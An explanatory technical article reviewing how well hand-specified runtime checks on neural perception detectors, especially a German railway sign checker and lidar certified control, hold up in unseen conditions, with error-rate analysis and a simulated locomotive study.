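# How far hand-specified runtime checks on neural perception outputs transfer to unseen conditions

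## What is a hand-specified check on a perception network, and what would it mean for it to transfer?

A perception network is a neural network that turns raw sensor data, most often camera images, into a description of a machine's surroundings. Self-driving cars depend on these networks, and engineers are trying them in driverless trains and in aircraft that land by camera. A detector is a perception network that finds objects in an image and classifies them, for example as a pedestrian, stop sign or runway.

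Engineers train detectors on examples because nobody can write down which patterns of pixels make up a pedestrian. Without an exact definition, they can't prove a detector correct. One response is to write a second, much smaller program by hand that tests each of the detector's reports against stated features while the system runs. For example, a certain railway stop sign should show two similar shapes at a known angle, and the lane lines of an American freeway should run parallel, about twelve feet apart. The program passes a report to the rest of the system if the features are present within stated tolerances, and rejects it otherwise. This program is a hand-specified check, or "check" for short, and the features and tolerances are its specification.

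People can read a hand-specified check, debate it and perhaps prove its code correct, but they can't do the same with the detector. Whoever wrote the check chose its features with particular signs, lighting and surroundings in mind, and a vehicle in service will encounter others. The check transfers if it still works in those new conditions.

### What a detector reports, and how it errs

A report usually has three parts: a bounding box, which is a rectangle around the object, a class label, and a confidence score. To grade a report afterwards, testers compare its box with the object's true box. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a study of runway detection, used the standard measure, which divides the area that the two boxes share by the area that they cover together:

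IoU = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that do not overlap score 0. Most applications count a score of 0.5 as a match. Dario and colleagues required 0.7 because a landing system has to locate the runway more precisely.

A detector can err by reporting an object that is absent or belongs to another class (a false detection), or by failing to report an object that is present (a missed object). *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) lists wrong class and wrong size as separate errors, but both fall under these two. Often one mistake is both a false detection and a missed object. For example, a detector that labels a stop signal "track free" has falsely detected a "track free" signal and missed the stop signal.

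A check running on the road lacks the labels that show which reports are wrong in a laboratory. A program that monitors a boiler can read the pressure, but as Cheng and colleagues point out, no instrument on a car gives the true list of pedestrians. The network's confidence score is a poor substitute. When Cheng and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then fed it 10,000 pictures of clothing, it assigned a digit to around 4,000 of them with a probability of 0.95 or more. A check therefore has to rely on other evidence, and their tutorial lists four candidates: a second source of data such as another sensor, knowledge of the domain, consistency over time, and the internal workings of the network.

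The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) classifies monitors by how they attach to the system. With internal monitors, the network itself is trained to signal uncertainty. External monitors are separate components that examine the network's inputs, hidden layers or outputs, or the readings of another sensor. Hand-specified checks are external, and most test whether the network's outputs are consistent. The survey's examples include a rule that an object should not flicker in and out of successive video frames, and highway code rules rewritten as logical assertions. A check on the shape of a sign does not fit neatly into one category, because it uses both the detector's output and the original pixels. Many of the survey's other methods are learned monitors, in which the boundary between accepting and rejecting is learned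 from data rather than set by a person. A second survey, *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025), concludes that no single monitor covers all the risks.

### Certified control

*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) makes the most developed argument for small hand-written checks. It starts from the premise that finding an answer is often much harder than checking one. For example, locating the lane lines in a photograph may take a large neural network, but testing whether two proposed curves are parallel takes a few lines of code.

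In their architecture, the main system finds the evidence and assembles a certificate, which contains the action it proposes (such as driving on at this speed), sensor data that support the action and, where needed, an interpretation of those data. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so the main system can choose which readings to include but cannot fabricate them. A small monitor then checks the certificate and blocks the action if the evidence is insufficient. The trusted base, meaning the parts that must work correctly for the safety claim to hold, shrinks to the monitor, the sensors, the actuators and the low-level control, and excludes the neural network.

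Jackson and colleagues worked this out most fully for lidar, a sensor that measures distance with reflected laser beams. Falling snow produces false reflections, which the main system removes before passing the remaining points to the monitor as a certificate. The monitor then tests that every point lies beyond the car's stopping distance, that the points span the lane, and that no gap between neighbouring points exceeds a set width. The monitor took 32 lines of code, against 2,162 for the main system's part, libraries included. On a one-tenth scale model car, with confetti for snow, the monitor accepted certificates when the way was clear. The experimenters also altered the main system so that it wrongly discarded reflections from plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches. This left a gap in the points, and the monitor refused the certificate.

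Jackson and colleagues make three demands on any such monitor:

- It should be verifiable: small and simple enough for formal proof or exhaustive testing.
- It should be tolerant, which means that it steps in only when the proposed action is a real risk.
- It should be sensitive, so that it keeps the vehicle safe across a wide range of ordinary conditions.

They argue that a conventional monitor, one that interprets the sensor data for itself, cannot meet all three. For example, a simple monitor without a snow filter will stop the car for snow on an empty road if it brakes when 10% of the lidar points are too close, but will let the car hit a motorcycle if it waits for 90%. A good snow filter solves both problems but makes the monitor too complicated to verify. They see the same pattern in existing products, where automatic emergency braking may act too late to prevent a collision, and schemes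 that use the car's full perception system are tolerant and sensitive but probably cannot be verified.

Jackson and colleagues argue from examples, and they word the conclusion cautiously, saying the combination "seems inevitably" to need complex perception. The argument is still persuasive for lidar. They admit that under their own remedy, a bug in the main system can produce a bad certificate and stop a car that was in no danger, and that stopping is not always safe.

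The remedy also works less well for cameras. A lidar point is physical evidence that a straight line through the air was clear, but a pixel is not informative on its own, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. Their lane-line monitor therefore had to filter the image for edges and brightness and measure how well the proposed lines matched the result. This puts some image interpretation back into the trusted base, and although it is simple, it depends on road paint and lighting.

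### The check's own errors

A check can be wrong in two ways as well. A false acceptance passes a false detection. A false rejection refuses a correct one. Suppose a detector makes 1,000 reports, of which 950 are correct and 50 are false, and the check sorts them like this:

| | Check accepts | Check refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Report is correct** | 893 (correct acceptance) | 57 (false rejection) |
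| **Report is false** | 2 (false acceptance) | 48 (correct rejection) |

The false acceptance rate is 2 of the 50 false reports, or 4%, and the false rejection rate is 57 of the 950 correct reports, or 6%. Because the two rates have separate denominators, both can stay the same in new conditions while the system becomes more dangerous. Suppose fog makes the detector worse, so that 200 of its 1,000 reports are false, but the check's rates don't change. The check now accepts 8 false reports instead of 2, and 760 reports in total instead of 895. The share of accepted reports that are false rises from about 0.2% to about 1%, even though the check itself has transferred perfectly well.

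A check is insensitive if it makes too many false acceptances and intolerant if it makes too many false rejections. Either rate is easy to bring to zero if the other is ignored, by rejecting everything or accepting everything. Dario and colleagues measured this trade-off on a runway detector that was wrong on 20.2% of test images. They put three monitors in series, one a hand-written rule on the aircraft's position and attitude and the other two fitted to data. With the monitors in place, wrong outputs that were accepted fell to 10.5% of test images, but the monitors also rejected 31.1% of test images on which the detector had been right, measured as a share of the whole test set. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) reports that, in an experiment on emergency landing for drones, a monitor sometimes reduced safety because it rejected good landing sites.

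### Objects that the detector never reports

A check that receives only reported objects cannot find missed ones, because a missed object has no box to crop or label to test. Roßbach and Leuschel (2025) state in *Certified control for train sign classification* that their railway sign check addresses only false detections, and that other measures must deal with signs the detector overlooks. A low confidence score is not a reliable warning either, because a missed object may leave no candidate detection at all, as *TRIM* (2026), a paper on monitoring lidar detectors, explains.

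Worse, every false rejection adds a missed object. If the check rejects a correct report of a stop sign and the train carries on, the check has created the hazard. The safety case must therefore cover what the system does after a rejection. Roßbach and Leuschel suggest using a map, so that the train can brake or act as if the sign said stop when the map shows a sign but no report of one has passed the check. Ferreira and colleagues describe using a second camera for the same purpose, where disagreement between the two views suggests a missed object. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) presents a learned monitor that predicts when a detector has missed a person.

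The lidar monitor avoids this problem because its certificate must show that the whole width of the lane is clear, so an overlooked branch leaves a gap in the evidence. A sign check requires evidence only when the network reports a sign, so a missed sign goes unchecked.

### Correct code and a fitting specification

Jackson and colleagues distinguish two proofs that are easily confused. The first shows that the monitor's code meets its specification. They wrote this proof by hand for the lidar monitor, and it was nearly routine because there was so little code. The second shows that meeting the specification provides the safety people want. For lidar, it relies on a small lemma. If the first and last points in a row lie within a distance δ of the lane's edges, and neighbouring points are never more than δ apart, then any stretch of the lane longer than δ contains at least one point. An obstacle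 wider and taller than the permitted gaps would therefore have blocked a beam and made the reading too short, and the monitor would have refused. They also checked the lemma by machine for rows of up to about a hundred points.

Even when the property is proved, a tall, thin pole can stand between the points, and a paper bag produces the same hole as a rock. Further work on the code will not close these gaps between the proved property and the world.

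A sign check has no such lemma, because nobody can derive from geometry that whatever shows two similar shapes at the right angle is a stop sign. Roßbach and Leuschel require their code to test accurately whether an image meets their definition of the sign. They have not yet proved that it does, though they expect the proof to be easy. They also write that if the checker is correct, all false positives will be removed, but a few pages later they write that the definition "is not flawless" and can let some through. These statements can both be true only if a "correct" checker needs a correct definition as well as correct code, and a proof about the code would not show that the definition is correct.

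Whether a check transfers depends on whether the features it specifies still go with the object in new conditions. A proof about the check's code holds in fog as well as in sunshine, but it doesn't guarantee that the specification still fits. In tests by Jackson and colleagues, one lane line had faded so far that its match with the image fell below the threshold, so the monitor rejected a real lane even though its code worked as intended.

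### Three forms of transfer

A condition is a stated combination of sign design, light, weather, viewpoint, camera and place. A check transfers to a set of conditions if both of its error rates stay within limits stated in advance and nobody used those conditions to design or tune it. The second requirement is easy to neglect because a hand-written rule has no training set, but somebody chose its tolerances after looking at some images, and those images are no longer unseen. In *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification*, the first version of the railway study, Roßbach and Leuschel (2023) called their results promising but said generalisation would need further investigation.

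At least three different things can be new, and they roughly match distinctions that Ferreira and colleagues draw for neural networks.

Unseen conditions can include new variants of the object, such as a sign of the same class with a different design. The survey's example is a pedestrian detector trained in summer that meets people in winter clothes. A check would probably produce a false rejection here, because the object is genuine but lacks the specified feature.

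In **new light and weather**, the object still has the feature, but glare, darkness, fog or rain keeps the image processing from extracting it. False rejection is again more likely than false acceptance, although blur can also bring a wrong shape within tolerance.

In **new scenes**, the surroundings are unusual, though the object and the light may be ordinary. Queuing cars hid the lane lines in some of the recordings that Jackson and colleagues used, which led to false rejections. False acceptances are more worrying. Jackson and colleagues discuss a video in which a car's perception system mistook a band of sunlight along a concrete barrier for a lane line. Their geometric test rejected that image, but they concede that such a line could have passed both of their visual tests.

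A check may manage one of these and fail another, so a single figure for "robustness" tells a buyer very little.

Unseen conditions can still fall inside the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system's makers declare it fit to operate. Transfer matters most there, in conditions the check's designers never tried, because the system should not be running outside the domain. In practice, the domain's boundary is hard to find. Dario and colleagues defined a domain for runway detection and found that only about 64% of the 12,212 training images in a public data set lay inside it. Cheng and colleagues observe that for complex systems the domain is often defined only implicitly, by the data the engineers collected, and in that case nobody can say whether it includes a stop sign half covered in snow.

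## How does a check on a sign's visual features reach its decision?

The railway sign check that Roßbach and Leuschel published in 2023 is short enough to follow from camera image to decision. They wrote it at Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf for KI-LOK, a German research project on testing AI components for trains. The project's case study is a self-driving locomotive that must obey small trackside signs in a shunting yard. They kept the same conditions and tolerances in the extended version of 2025.

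### Three signs that differ by an angle

The check covers three signs. Sh0 means stop, Sh1 means that the track is free, and Wn7 also allows the train to pass. Each is a white disc divided into two half-discs by a black stripe. The stripe is horizontal on Sh0, at 45 degrees on Sh1 and vertical on Wn7, so a detector that confuses the angles could cause a train to pass a stop sign.

German railway rules already define a signal's appearance in words, and the pictures only illustrate it, according to the *Zusammenstellung der Bestimmungen der Eisenbahn-Signalordnung 1959* (2015), a compilation of the signal rules by the Eisenbahn-Bundesamt, the federal railway authority. The Wikimedia page *Sh 1/Ra 12 (German railway signal)* describes Sh1 as a black stripe rising to the right on a round white disc.

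Roßbach and Leuschel write that it is often hard to define a class of images formally, so instead of turning this description into code, they chose features that an algorithm can detect, namely two separate outlines of similar size, both at a known angle. Their specification omits the black and white colors and the round shape, so two parallel bars of the right size would pass, as would two half-discs.

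The approach also depends on the three signs sharing one design. In their final report on KI-LOK, *Prüfverfahren für KI-basierte Komponenten im Eisenbahnbetrieb*, Leuschel, Gruteser and Roßbach (2024) list nine classes of sign that matter for shunting, but they see little promise in extending the check beyond the three it covers.

### From the camera image to outlines

For each sign the detector reports, the check receives a certificate containing the whole camera image, the claimed class and the bounding box. The check then takes eight steps, each of which depends on an assumption about the world.

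| Step | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Crop the image to the bounding box | The box fits tightly around one whole sign |
| Resize the crop to 206 by 206 pixels | The box is roughly as wide as the sign and as high as the sign, and the sign is large enough in the image to stay sharp |
| Convert the crop to greyscale | The parts of the sign differ in brightness and not only in colour |
| Find contours, the closed curves around patches of the image | The white half-discs contrast with the stripe and with whatever is behind the sign |
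| Discard contours whose area is too small or too large | The outline of each half-disc is whole, and each takes up the usual share of the box |
| Fit a straight line to each remaining contour | No snow, dirt or branch hides part of the half-disc and turns the line |
| Look for two contours of similar area and angle | Few things other than a sign show such a pair |
| Compare their angle with 0, 45 or 90 degrees | The sign and the camera are both close to level, and the view is near-frontal |

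The whole sequence takes about 0.7 milliseconds on a desktop processor.

The contour step depends on a setting that neither version of the study describes. The program uses OpenCV, a free library of image-processing functions. According to OpenCV's manual page *Contours*, the contour-finding function treats every pixel above zero as white and detects white objects on a black background. The manual therefore recommends first converting the image to pure black and white with a brightness threshold or an edge detector.

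Almost no pixel in an ordinary greyscale photograph is exactly zero, so without the extra conversion the function would find little more than the border of the crop. The prototype does find the half-discs, so its code presumably includes such a step. The threshold determines how much brighter the white paint must be than the black. It is not among the five published tolerances, although it matters more than any of them for predicting whether the check will work at dusk.

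Leuschel and colleagues acknowledge some of these assumptions. They say the check needs sufficient image quality and rejects some correct signs because they are too small in the image or because the crop has shifted off the sign.

### The six conditions

The last four steps apply six conditions. Let c₁ and c₂ be two contours, A the area of a contour, and σ its angle to the horizontal in degrees. The crop has height h and width w, and a is the angle that the claimed sign should show. The program accepts the report if the crop contains at least one pair of contours that meets all six:

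1. (1 − δ₁) A(c₁) ≤ A(c₂) ≤ (1 + δ₁) A(c₁), so the areas are similar.
2. (1 − δ₂) σ(c₁) ≤ σ(c₂) ≤ (1 + δ₂) σ(c₁), so the angles are similar.
3. δ₃ h ≤ A(cᵢ) ≤ δ₄ h for both contours, which limits their size relative to the crop's height.
4. δ₃ w ≤ A(cᵢ) ≤ δ₄ w for both contours, which does the same for the width.
5. c₁ ∩ c₂ = ∅, so the contours have no point in common.
6. |σ(cᵢ) − a| ≤ 90 δ₅ for both contours, so each is close to the expected angle.

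The prototype sets δ₁, δ₂ and δ₅ to 0.2, δ₃ to 0.1 and δ₄ to 0.3. The calculations below apply these values to the printed formulas. Roßbach and Leuschel did not publish these calculations, and their code may differ from the formulas.

The check that was run almost certainly differs from the printed version in conditions 3 and 4, which compare an area with a length. The crop is 206 pixels high, so a contour would need an area between 20.6 and 61.8 square pixels, about that of a round speck five to nine pixels across. On a sign that fills the crop, with a stripe one fifth as wide as the disc, each half-disc covers about 12,400 square pixels, so the printed conditions would refuse every such sign. The two conditions are also identical after the resize, which makes the height and width equal.

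Each contour is most likely meant to cover between 10% and 30% of the crop's area. Each half-disc in the example covers 29%, and would exceed the upper limit if the stripe were thinner than about 19% of the disc's diameter. The lower limit excludes loose boxes. If the box's sides are more than about 1.7 times the disc's diameter, each half-disc covers less than 10% of the crop and the check rejects the sign.

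Condition 5 can hold even when one contour lies entirely inside the other. Roßbach and Leuschel explain it as a requirement that the areas do not overlap, but they define a contour as a set of points, and OpenCV's contours follow the boundary of a shape, so nested contours need not share any points. Suppose the crop shows a level rectangular frame, 160 by 70 pixels on the outside, with a border five pixels thick. Its outer contour encloses 11,200 square pixels and its inner contour 9,000. The areas are within 20% of each other, both fall within the 10% to 30% range, and both contours are level. A single frame would therefore pass as a stop sign unless the code ignores nested contours, which OpenCV allows.

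Background clutter creates more chances for a false acceptance, because one suitable pair of contours is enough for the check to accept. Ten contours make 45 pairs, and adding another contour can never turn an acceptance into a refusal.

### Which angles pass

The angle of a contour comes from the line that the program fits to it. If v is the direction of that line and e₁ is a vector of length 1 pointing right, then

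σ(c) = 180 · arccos(e₁ · v) / (π · |v|)

Condition 2 is not equally strict for the three signs because its tolerance is 20% of the angle. If the two halves of a stop sign measure 2 and 3 degrees, they fail in either order, because the allowed range is 1.6 to 2.4 around 2 degrees and 2.4 to 3.6 around 3 degrees. Two halves of a Wn7 sign at 88 and 89 degrees also differ by one degree, but they pass because the range around 88 degrees is 70.4 to 105.6.

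In general, the two angles may differ by up to a fifth of the larger one. That allows 18 degrees when the larger angle is 90, but only 0.6 degrees when it is 3. The test is therefore strictest for a stop sign that hangs almost level and that the camera sees almost straight. Tilting a shape 200 pixels long by one degree shifts its end by about 3.5 pixels, an error that blur or a patch of dirt could easily cause. A fixed limit of, say, five degrees would be equally strict at every angle.

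*Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues, 2024) shows a genuine Sh0 sign that the check rejected, and reports unexpectedly many false rejections in certain scenes with stop signs. It does not give a cause. Condition 2 could cause these rejections, but so could the small signs and shifted crops that Leuschel and colleagues describe.

This weakness is most serious for stop signs. Under the German signal rules, a train driver who cannot make out a signal must assume the meaning that requires the most caution. The check instead rejects a report of a doubtful stop sign, so another part of the system has to stop the train.

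Condition 6 is looser, allowing 90 × 0.2 = 18 degrees of tilt in either direction. The check therefore accepts angles up to 18 degrees for Sh0, from 27 to 63 degrees for Sh1, and from 72 to 108 degrees for Wn7, and these ranges do not overlap. If the detector labels a level stop sign "track free", the measured angle of the half-discs is about 0 degrees, far below the 27 that Sh1 requires, and the check rejects the label unless something else in the crop matches. The angle test is well suited to catching this error, which is the check's most important job.

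With the generous tilt limit, the check can accept an image that does not show a stop sign. Roßbach and Leuschel show one such image that met every condition for Sh0, and they note that a tilt limit below 8 degrees would have excluded it. The stricter limit would also reject a real stop sign that appears to lean by 8 degrees because of a bent post or a tilted camera.

The resize can change the angle before the program measures it. Suppose the detector draws a box twice as wide as it is high around a correct Sh1 sign. Squeezing the box into a square halves the width relative to the height, so the slope of the stripe doubles:

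tan σ = 2 × tan 45° = 2, which gives σ = 63.4°

The upper limit for Sh1 is 63 degrees, so the check rejects a correct sign measured at 63.4 degrees. Roßbach and Leuschel define σ as a whole number, and a program that rounded 63.4 to 63 would accept the sign. If the sign also leans, a less elongated box is enough to cause a rejection. For example, the check rejects a stripe that appears at 55 degrees once the box is 1.4 times as wide as it is high.

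Distortion can also cause a false acceptance. If a stop sign appears to lean by 15 degrees in a box twice as wide as it is high, it measures 28 degrees after the resize, which is inside the range for Sh1. If the detector has mislabelled this sign "track free", the angle test no longer catches the mistake. Both the lean and the shape of the box would have to be unusual, but a partly hidden sign or two signs in one box might produce such a shape.

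However, the resize helps when the detector draws a tight box around the sign. Seen from the side, a disc looks like a narrow ellipse and its 45-degree stripe looks steeper. Stretching the tight box into a square restores the circle and, apart from perspective effects, the stripe's original angle. With such a box, the check can therefore tolerate a sideways view much better than its fixed angles suggest.

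The formula also loses the direction of the slope. The fitting function returns a unit vector along the line, according to OpenCV, and the formula uses only its horizontal component. If both vectors point right, a stripe that rises to the right at 45 degrees and one that falls at the same angle have the same horizontal component, so both measure 45 degrees. The mirror image of Sh1 would therefore pass, although the official description requires the stripe to rise to the right. For the same reason, two shapes that tilt 17 degrees in opposite directions, like a shallow V, would count as parallel and could pass as a stop sign.

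### What a proof of the program would cover

There is still no proof that the code meets its specification. Roßbach and Leuschel write in the 2025 version that their work provides one, but two later passages leave it to future work. They plan to rewrite the Python prototype in a type-safe language, whose compiler catches certain programming errors, and then verify it. They suggest Z3, a tool that automatically checks whether logical formulas can be true.

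A successful proof would show that, for every possible list of contours and every claimed class, the program accepts exactly when the list contains a pair that meets the six conditions. No set of test images could show this. The proof would rule out a reversed comparison, a mistyped tolerance or a mix-up between the angles for Sh0 and Sh1.

A proof of the check would take the contours as given. Roßbach and Leuschel assume OpenCV finds them correctly, and they describe the library as "proven-in-use", meaning that engineers trust it because it is widely used, although nobody has formally verified it. The trusted base therefore includes the library's functions for contours, areas and lines, as well as the few lines of comparisons. Some of these functions have limits even when they work as documented. OpenCV's *Structural analysis and shape descriptors* warns that the area function almost certainly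 gives a wrong result for an outline that crosses itself, as a ragged one in a noisy image might. A proof would have to exclude such outlines or show that the program handles them safely.

A proof that the program meets conditions 3 and 4 as printed would certify a program that accepts specks and rejects signs. Whoever attempted this proof would probably discover the mistake before finishing, because they would have to state whether each quantity is an area or a length. The unequal treatment of stop signs in condition 2 could still go unnoticed, because it involves no clash of units.

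Some useful properties of the specification can also be proved. For example, no single pair of contours can meet the conditions for both stop and "track free", because no angle is both at most 18 degrees and at least 27. That result would hold for every image, including the leaning stop sign in the wide box, but it would not prevent the false acceptance there, because the resize turned the stripe to 28 degrees before the program applied any of the six conditions.

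## What happened when the railway sign check was tested on new images?

Roßbach and Leuschel ran the Düsseldorf group's sign check on two large sets of artificial images, one for the 2023 paper and one for the 2025 version. In 2024 the group also connected it to a simulated locomotive. The check let almost no false detections through in any of these tests, but it also rejected many correct ones, and in the simulation those rejections made the locomotive less safe.

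### How the group made its test images

No public collection of railway images contained the three signs, so Roßbach and Leuschel made their own. They took a small number of pictures of signs, altered them at random, and pasted between one and four onto each frame of video filmed from the front of a train. The 2023 set used footage from the web and had 28,283 images with 43,638 signs. For the 2025 version, they made a new set from the project's own videos, which they considered closer to the real shunting yard. It had 45,472 images with 74,935 signs.

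Both sets used the same alterations:

- mirroring the sign from left to right
- adding noise that turns scattered pixels black or white, at levels of 0.05 and 0.075
- scaling the picture to a square of 50, 100, 213, 416 or 832 pixels and back again, which removes detail at the small sizes
- blurring it by averaging over squares of 3, 5 or 7 pixels
- changing its brightness, at levels of 0.5 and 1.5

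Mirroring is an odd choice for these signs. It hardly changes a horizontal or vertical stripe, but it reverses the slope on Sh1, and the check cannot detect that reversal. If the mirrored signs kept their Sh1 label, which seems likely, the test counted the check as correct when it missed the reversal.

The detectors were three sizes of YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, with 3.2, 11.2 and 25.9 million parameters. Roßbach and Leuschel trained them further on real pictures that they had labelled by hand, and used the generated images only for testing. On the test portion of the hand-labelled pictures, the largest detector scored 0.93 on a standard accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, the middle one 0.90 and the smallest 0.83. But on the generated images of 2025, the middle detector correctly detected 65% of the signs and the largest only 56%. Roßbach and Leuschel acknowledge that the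 generated images differ a good deal from the real training pictures. They made the alterations strong on purpose, to provoke mistakes that the check could catch.

### What the check let through and what it refused

The counts below come from both versions of the study. The last column is calculated from them.

| Test and detector | False detections, without → with check | Correct detections, without → with check | Correct detections refused |
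|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, small­est | 4,597 → 2 | 25,514 → 21,714 | 14.9% |
| 2023, middle | 3,545 → 3 | 26,790 → 22,831 | 14.8% |
| 2023, largest | 5,944 → 0 | 22,728 → 20,460 | 10.0% |
| 2025, smallest | 17,440 → 1 | 40,563 → 32,902 | 18.9% |
| 2025, middle | 3,044 → 1 | 49,052 → 39,843 | 18.8% |
| 2025, largest | 10,135 → 0 | 41,598 → 37,793 | 9.1% |

In 2025 the check accepted 2 of 30,619 false detections. Roßbach and Leuschel report a precision (the share of accepted detections that are correct) of around 99.9982%, which matches the combined counts for the three detectors. However, all three detectors worked on the same images, and those images contain many altered copies of a few sign pictures, so the evidence is much weaker than the totals suggest.

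The study also doesn't break the 30,619 false detections down by type. Some may be stop signs labelled "track free", which the angle test should catch easily. Others may be patches of background, which the check rejects only if they lack a suitable pair of shapes. Either type could make up most of the total.

Roßbach and Leuschel wanted the check to reduce false detections considerably "without a significant increase in false negatives" (missed objects). It achieved the first aim on these images but not the second. Assuming each correct detection belongs to a different sign, the number of signs without an accepted correct report rose by 36% for the middle detector, from 25,883 to 35,092. The increase was 22% for the smallest detector and 11% for the largest.

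The refusal rate also depends heavily on the detector. In 2025 the check refused 18.9% of the smallest detector's correct detections and 9.1% of the largest's, though both had found about the same number of signs in the same images. The check's code was the same for both, but the boxes it received and the signs in them differed. The largest detector may have drawn tighter boxes, which would fit the check's known trouble with shifted crops, but nobody has published a test of this. Either way, an operator who replaces the detector can't assume that the old false rejection rate still applies.

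Between the two tests, the refusal rate rose by about four percentage points for the two smaller detectors and fell by one point for the largest. This is hard to reconcile with the final report on KI-LOK, in which Leuschel and colleagues write that experiments and improvements to the algorithm had kept the loss of recall to a minimum, but the 2025 images may just have been harder.

### Doubts about the counting

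All these percentages depend on how the study decided which detections were correct. For each detection, Roßbach and Leuschel found the pasted sign with the closest centre. They counted the detection as correct if the classes matched, however badly the two boxes fitted. They say they ignored how well the boxes fitted for simplicity.

Under this rule, a detector that mistakes a bush for an Sh1 sign is credited with a correct detection if the nearest pasted sign is an Sh1. If the check then rightly refuses the bush, that counts as a false rejection. A box that covers only half a sign also counts as correct, though refusing it is at least defensible. The refusal rates in the table therefore probably overstate how often the check refuses real, well-located signs. A stricter rule, such as the overlap threshold of 0.7 that Dario and colleagues used for runways, would separate refusals of such signs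 from refusals of wrong or poorly placed boxes.

The rule also lets two detections of the same sign both count as correct, so the denominators may be larger than the number of different signs the detectors found.

One sentence in the 2025 version says that a correct detection refused by the check counts as a false positive in the results. The published numbers contradict this, because the check refused 7,661 correct detections from the smallest detector, yet the results list 1 false positive for it instead of 7,662. The discussion that follows counts these refusals as new false negatives, which is the usual method and fits the published numbers.

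The footage also contained real signals. In one generated image, the detector mistook a real switch signal for Sh1, and the check rejected the detection. This is evidence in the check's favour, because a detector would make this kind of mistake in service. But nobody had labelled the real signals, so Roßbach and Leuschel left them out of the analysis.

Leuschel and colleagues make the stronger claim in the final report that, given sufficient image quality, the check recognised and distinguished the three signs in 100% of cases in all tests. But they don't define sufficient quality independently of the check's own verdict. This makes the claim uninformative, because any sign the check refused can be attributed to poor image quality.

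### The recall printed in 2025

Recall is the share of the signs present that the system reports correctly. The 2025 version defines it this way, but the printed values do not follow the definition. Take the smallest detector. There were 74,935 signs and the detector made 58,003 detections, which leaves 16,932. With the check running, 32,902 correct detections remained. The printed recall of 0.66 comes from

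32,902 / (32,902 + 16,932) = 0.66

This denominator leaves out the 7,661 correct detections that the check refused, although in each case a sign was present and the system ended up without a report of it. It also leaves out the 17,440 false detections, many of which were probably real signs with the wrong label. Dividing by all the signs gives

32,902 / 74,935 = 0.44

The first formula reproduces, to two decimal places, all six recall values printed in 2025, and the second reproduces all six printed in 2023. Roßbach and Leuschel don't mention a change of method, so the difference looks like a mistake.

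The slip carries over into the F-score, which combines precision P and recall R into one number:

F = 2PR / (P + R)

In the table below, each pair shows the value without the check and then with it.

| Detector, 2025 | Recall as printed | Recall over all signs | F-score as printed | F-score over all signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.71 → 0.66 | 0.54 → 0.44 | 0.70 → 0.79 | 0.61 → 0.61 |
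| Middle | 0.68 → 0.64 | 0.65 → 0.53 | 0.79 → 0.78 | 0.77 → 0.69 |
| Largest | 0.64 → 0.62 | 0.56 → 0.50 | 0.71 → 0.77 | 0.66 → 0.67 |

Roßbach and Leuschel report that the check improved the F-score for some detectors. When all signs are counted, the gain of 0.09 for the smallest detector disappears, and the gain of 0.06 for the largest shrinks to about 0.01. For the middle detector, a loss of 0.01 grows to 0.08. This detector had the fewest false detections, so removing them did little to offset the correct detections that the check also rejected.

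The change of formula also distorts the comparison between the two versions. In the printed tables, recall with the check rises from 0.50, 0.52 and 0.47 in 2023 to 0.66, 0.64 and 0.62 in 2025. When recall is calculated the same way for both years, the 2025 values are 0.44, 0.53 and 0.50, so there was no general improvement.

None of this changes the main result, which is that false detections nearly disappeared. Roßbach and Leuschel also write that they weren't aiming for better scores and don't expect them to carry over to actual systems. The F-score is a poor measure here because it weights precision and recall equally and doesn't account for which sign the system got wrong. Accepting a false "track free" can cause a collision, while rejecting a correct one usually causes a delay of a few minutes.

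### A simulated locomotive

The effect of a refusal depends on what the train does next, which separate images cannot show. Gruteser and colleagues therefore put the detector and the check in control of a simulated locomotive. A mathematical model of a small shunting yard tracked the train, the signals and the points. At each step, the program picked a real image from videos of the case-study track that matched the train's position and the state of the signal. The detector processed the image, the check accepted or refused any report, and the controller calculated how far the train could go. Then either the train moved (75% probability) or something in the yard, such as a signal, changed (25%).

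Some runs added a safety shield, a rule layer that used a map of the signals' locations. The shield ignored reports of signals anywhere else. If the train reached a mapped signal and no report of it had arrived, the shield held the train in front of the signal.

Gruteser and colleagues tested the check in three forms: switched off, applied to every sign, and applied to every sign except stop signs. They ran each form with and without the shield, 500 times per setting. A run ended when a dangerous situation arose or the train could not go any further.

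| Shield | Check | Safe runs | Distance | False detections passed on | Correct detections passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Off | 100% | 6.4 | 500 | none given |
| No | Not on stop signs | 100% | 6.1 | 500 | none given |
| No | On all signs | 63.2% | 221.2 | 0 | 2,335 |
| Yes | Off | 82.8% | 247.8 | 20,611 | 9,155 |
| Yes | Not on stop signs | 80.4% | 247.0 | 20,993 | 8,929 |
| Yes | On all signs | 63.0% | 216.8 | 0 | 2,094 |

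The two perfect scores mean very little, because the train never came close enough to a real signal to detect it. Gruteser and colleagues note that not driving at all would be 100% safe but useless. The detector often reported stop signs that weren't there, and without the shield or a check on stop signs, the first such report stopped the train for good. Each of the 500 runs had one false detection.

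The check solved this problem by removing every false detection, and the train covered 221 units instead of 6. But the shield also solved it by ignoring detected signals where the map had none, and it led to fewer dangerous runs than the check did. Adding the check to the shield increased dangerous runs from 86 to 185 out of 500 (safe runs fell from 82.8% to 63.0%), a difference too large to be due to chance.

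### How a false rejection became an overrun signal

Gruteser and colleagues had not expected this result, and they replayed the runs to find the cause. It was a particular sequence of events:

1. The train approaches a signal that allows it to pass. The detector reports it correctly and the check accepts the report.
2. The controller gives the train permission to pass. The shield now has its report for this signal and no longer holds the train back.
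3. The signal changes to stop.
4. The detector reports the stop sign correctly, but the check refuses the report.
5. The controller receives no report, so it has no reason to change its plan, and the train passes the signal at stop.

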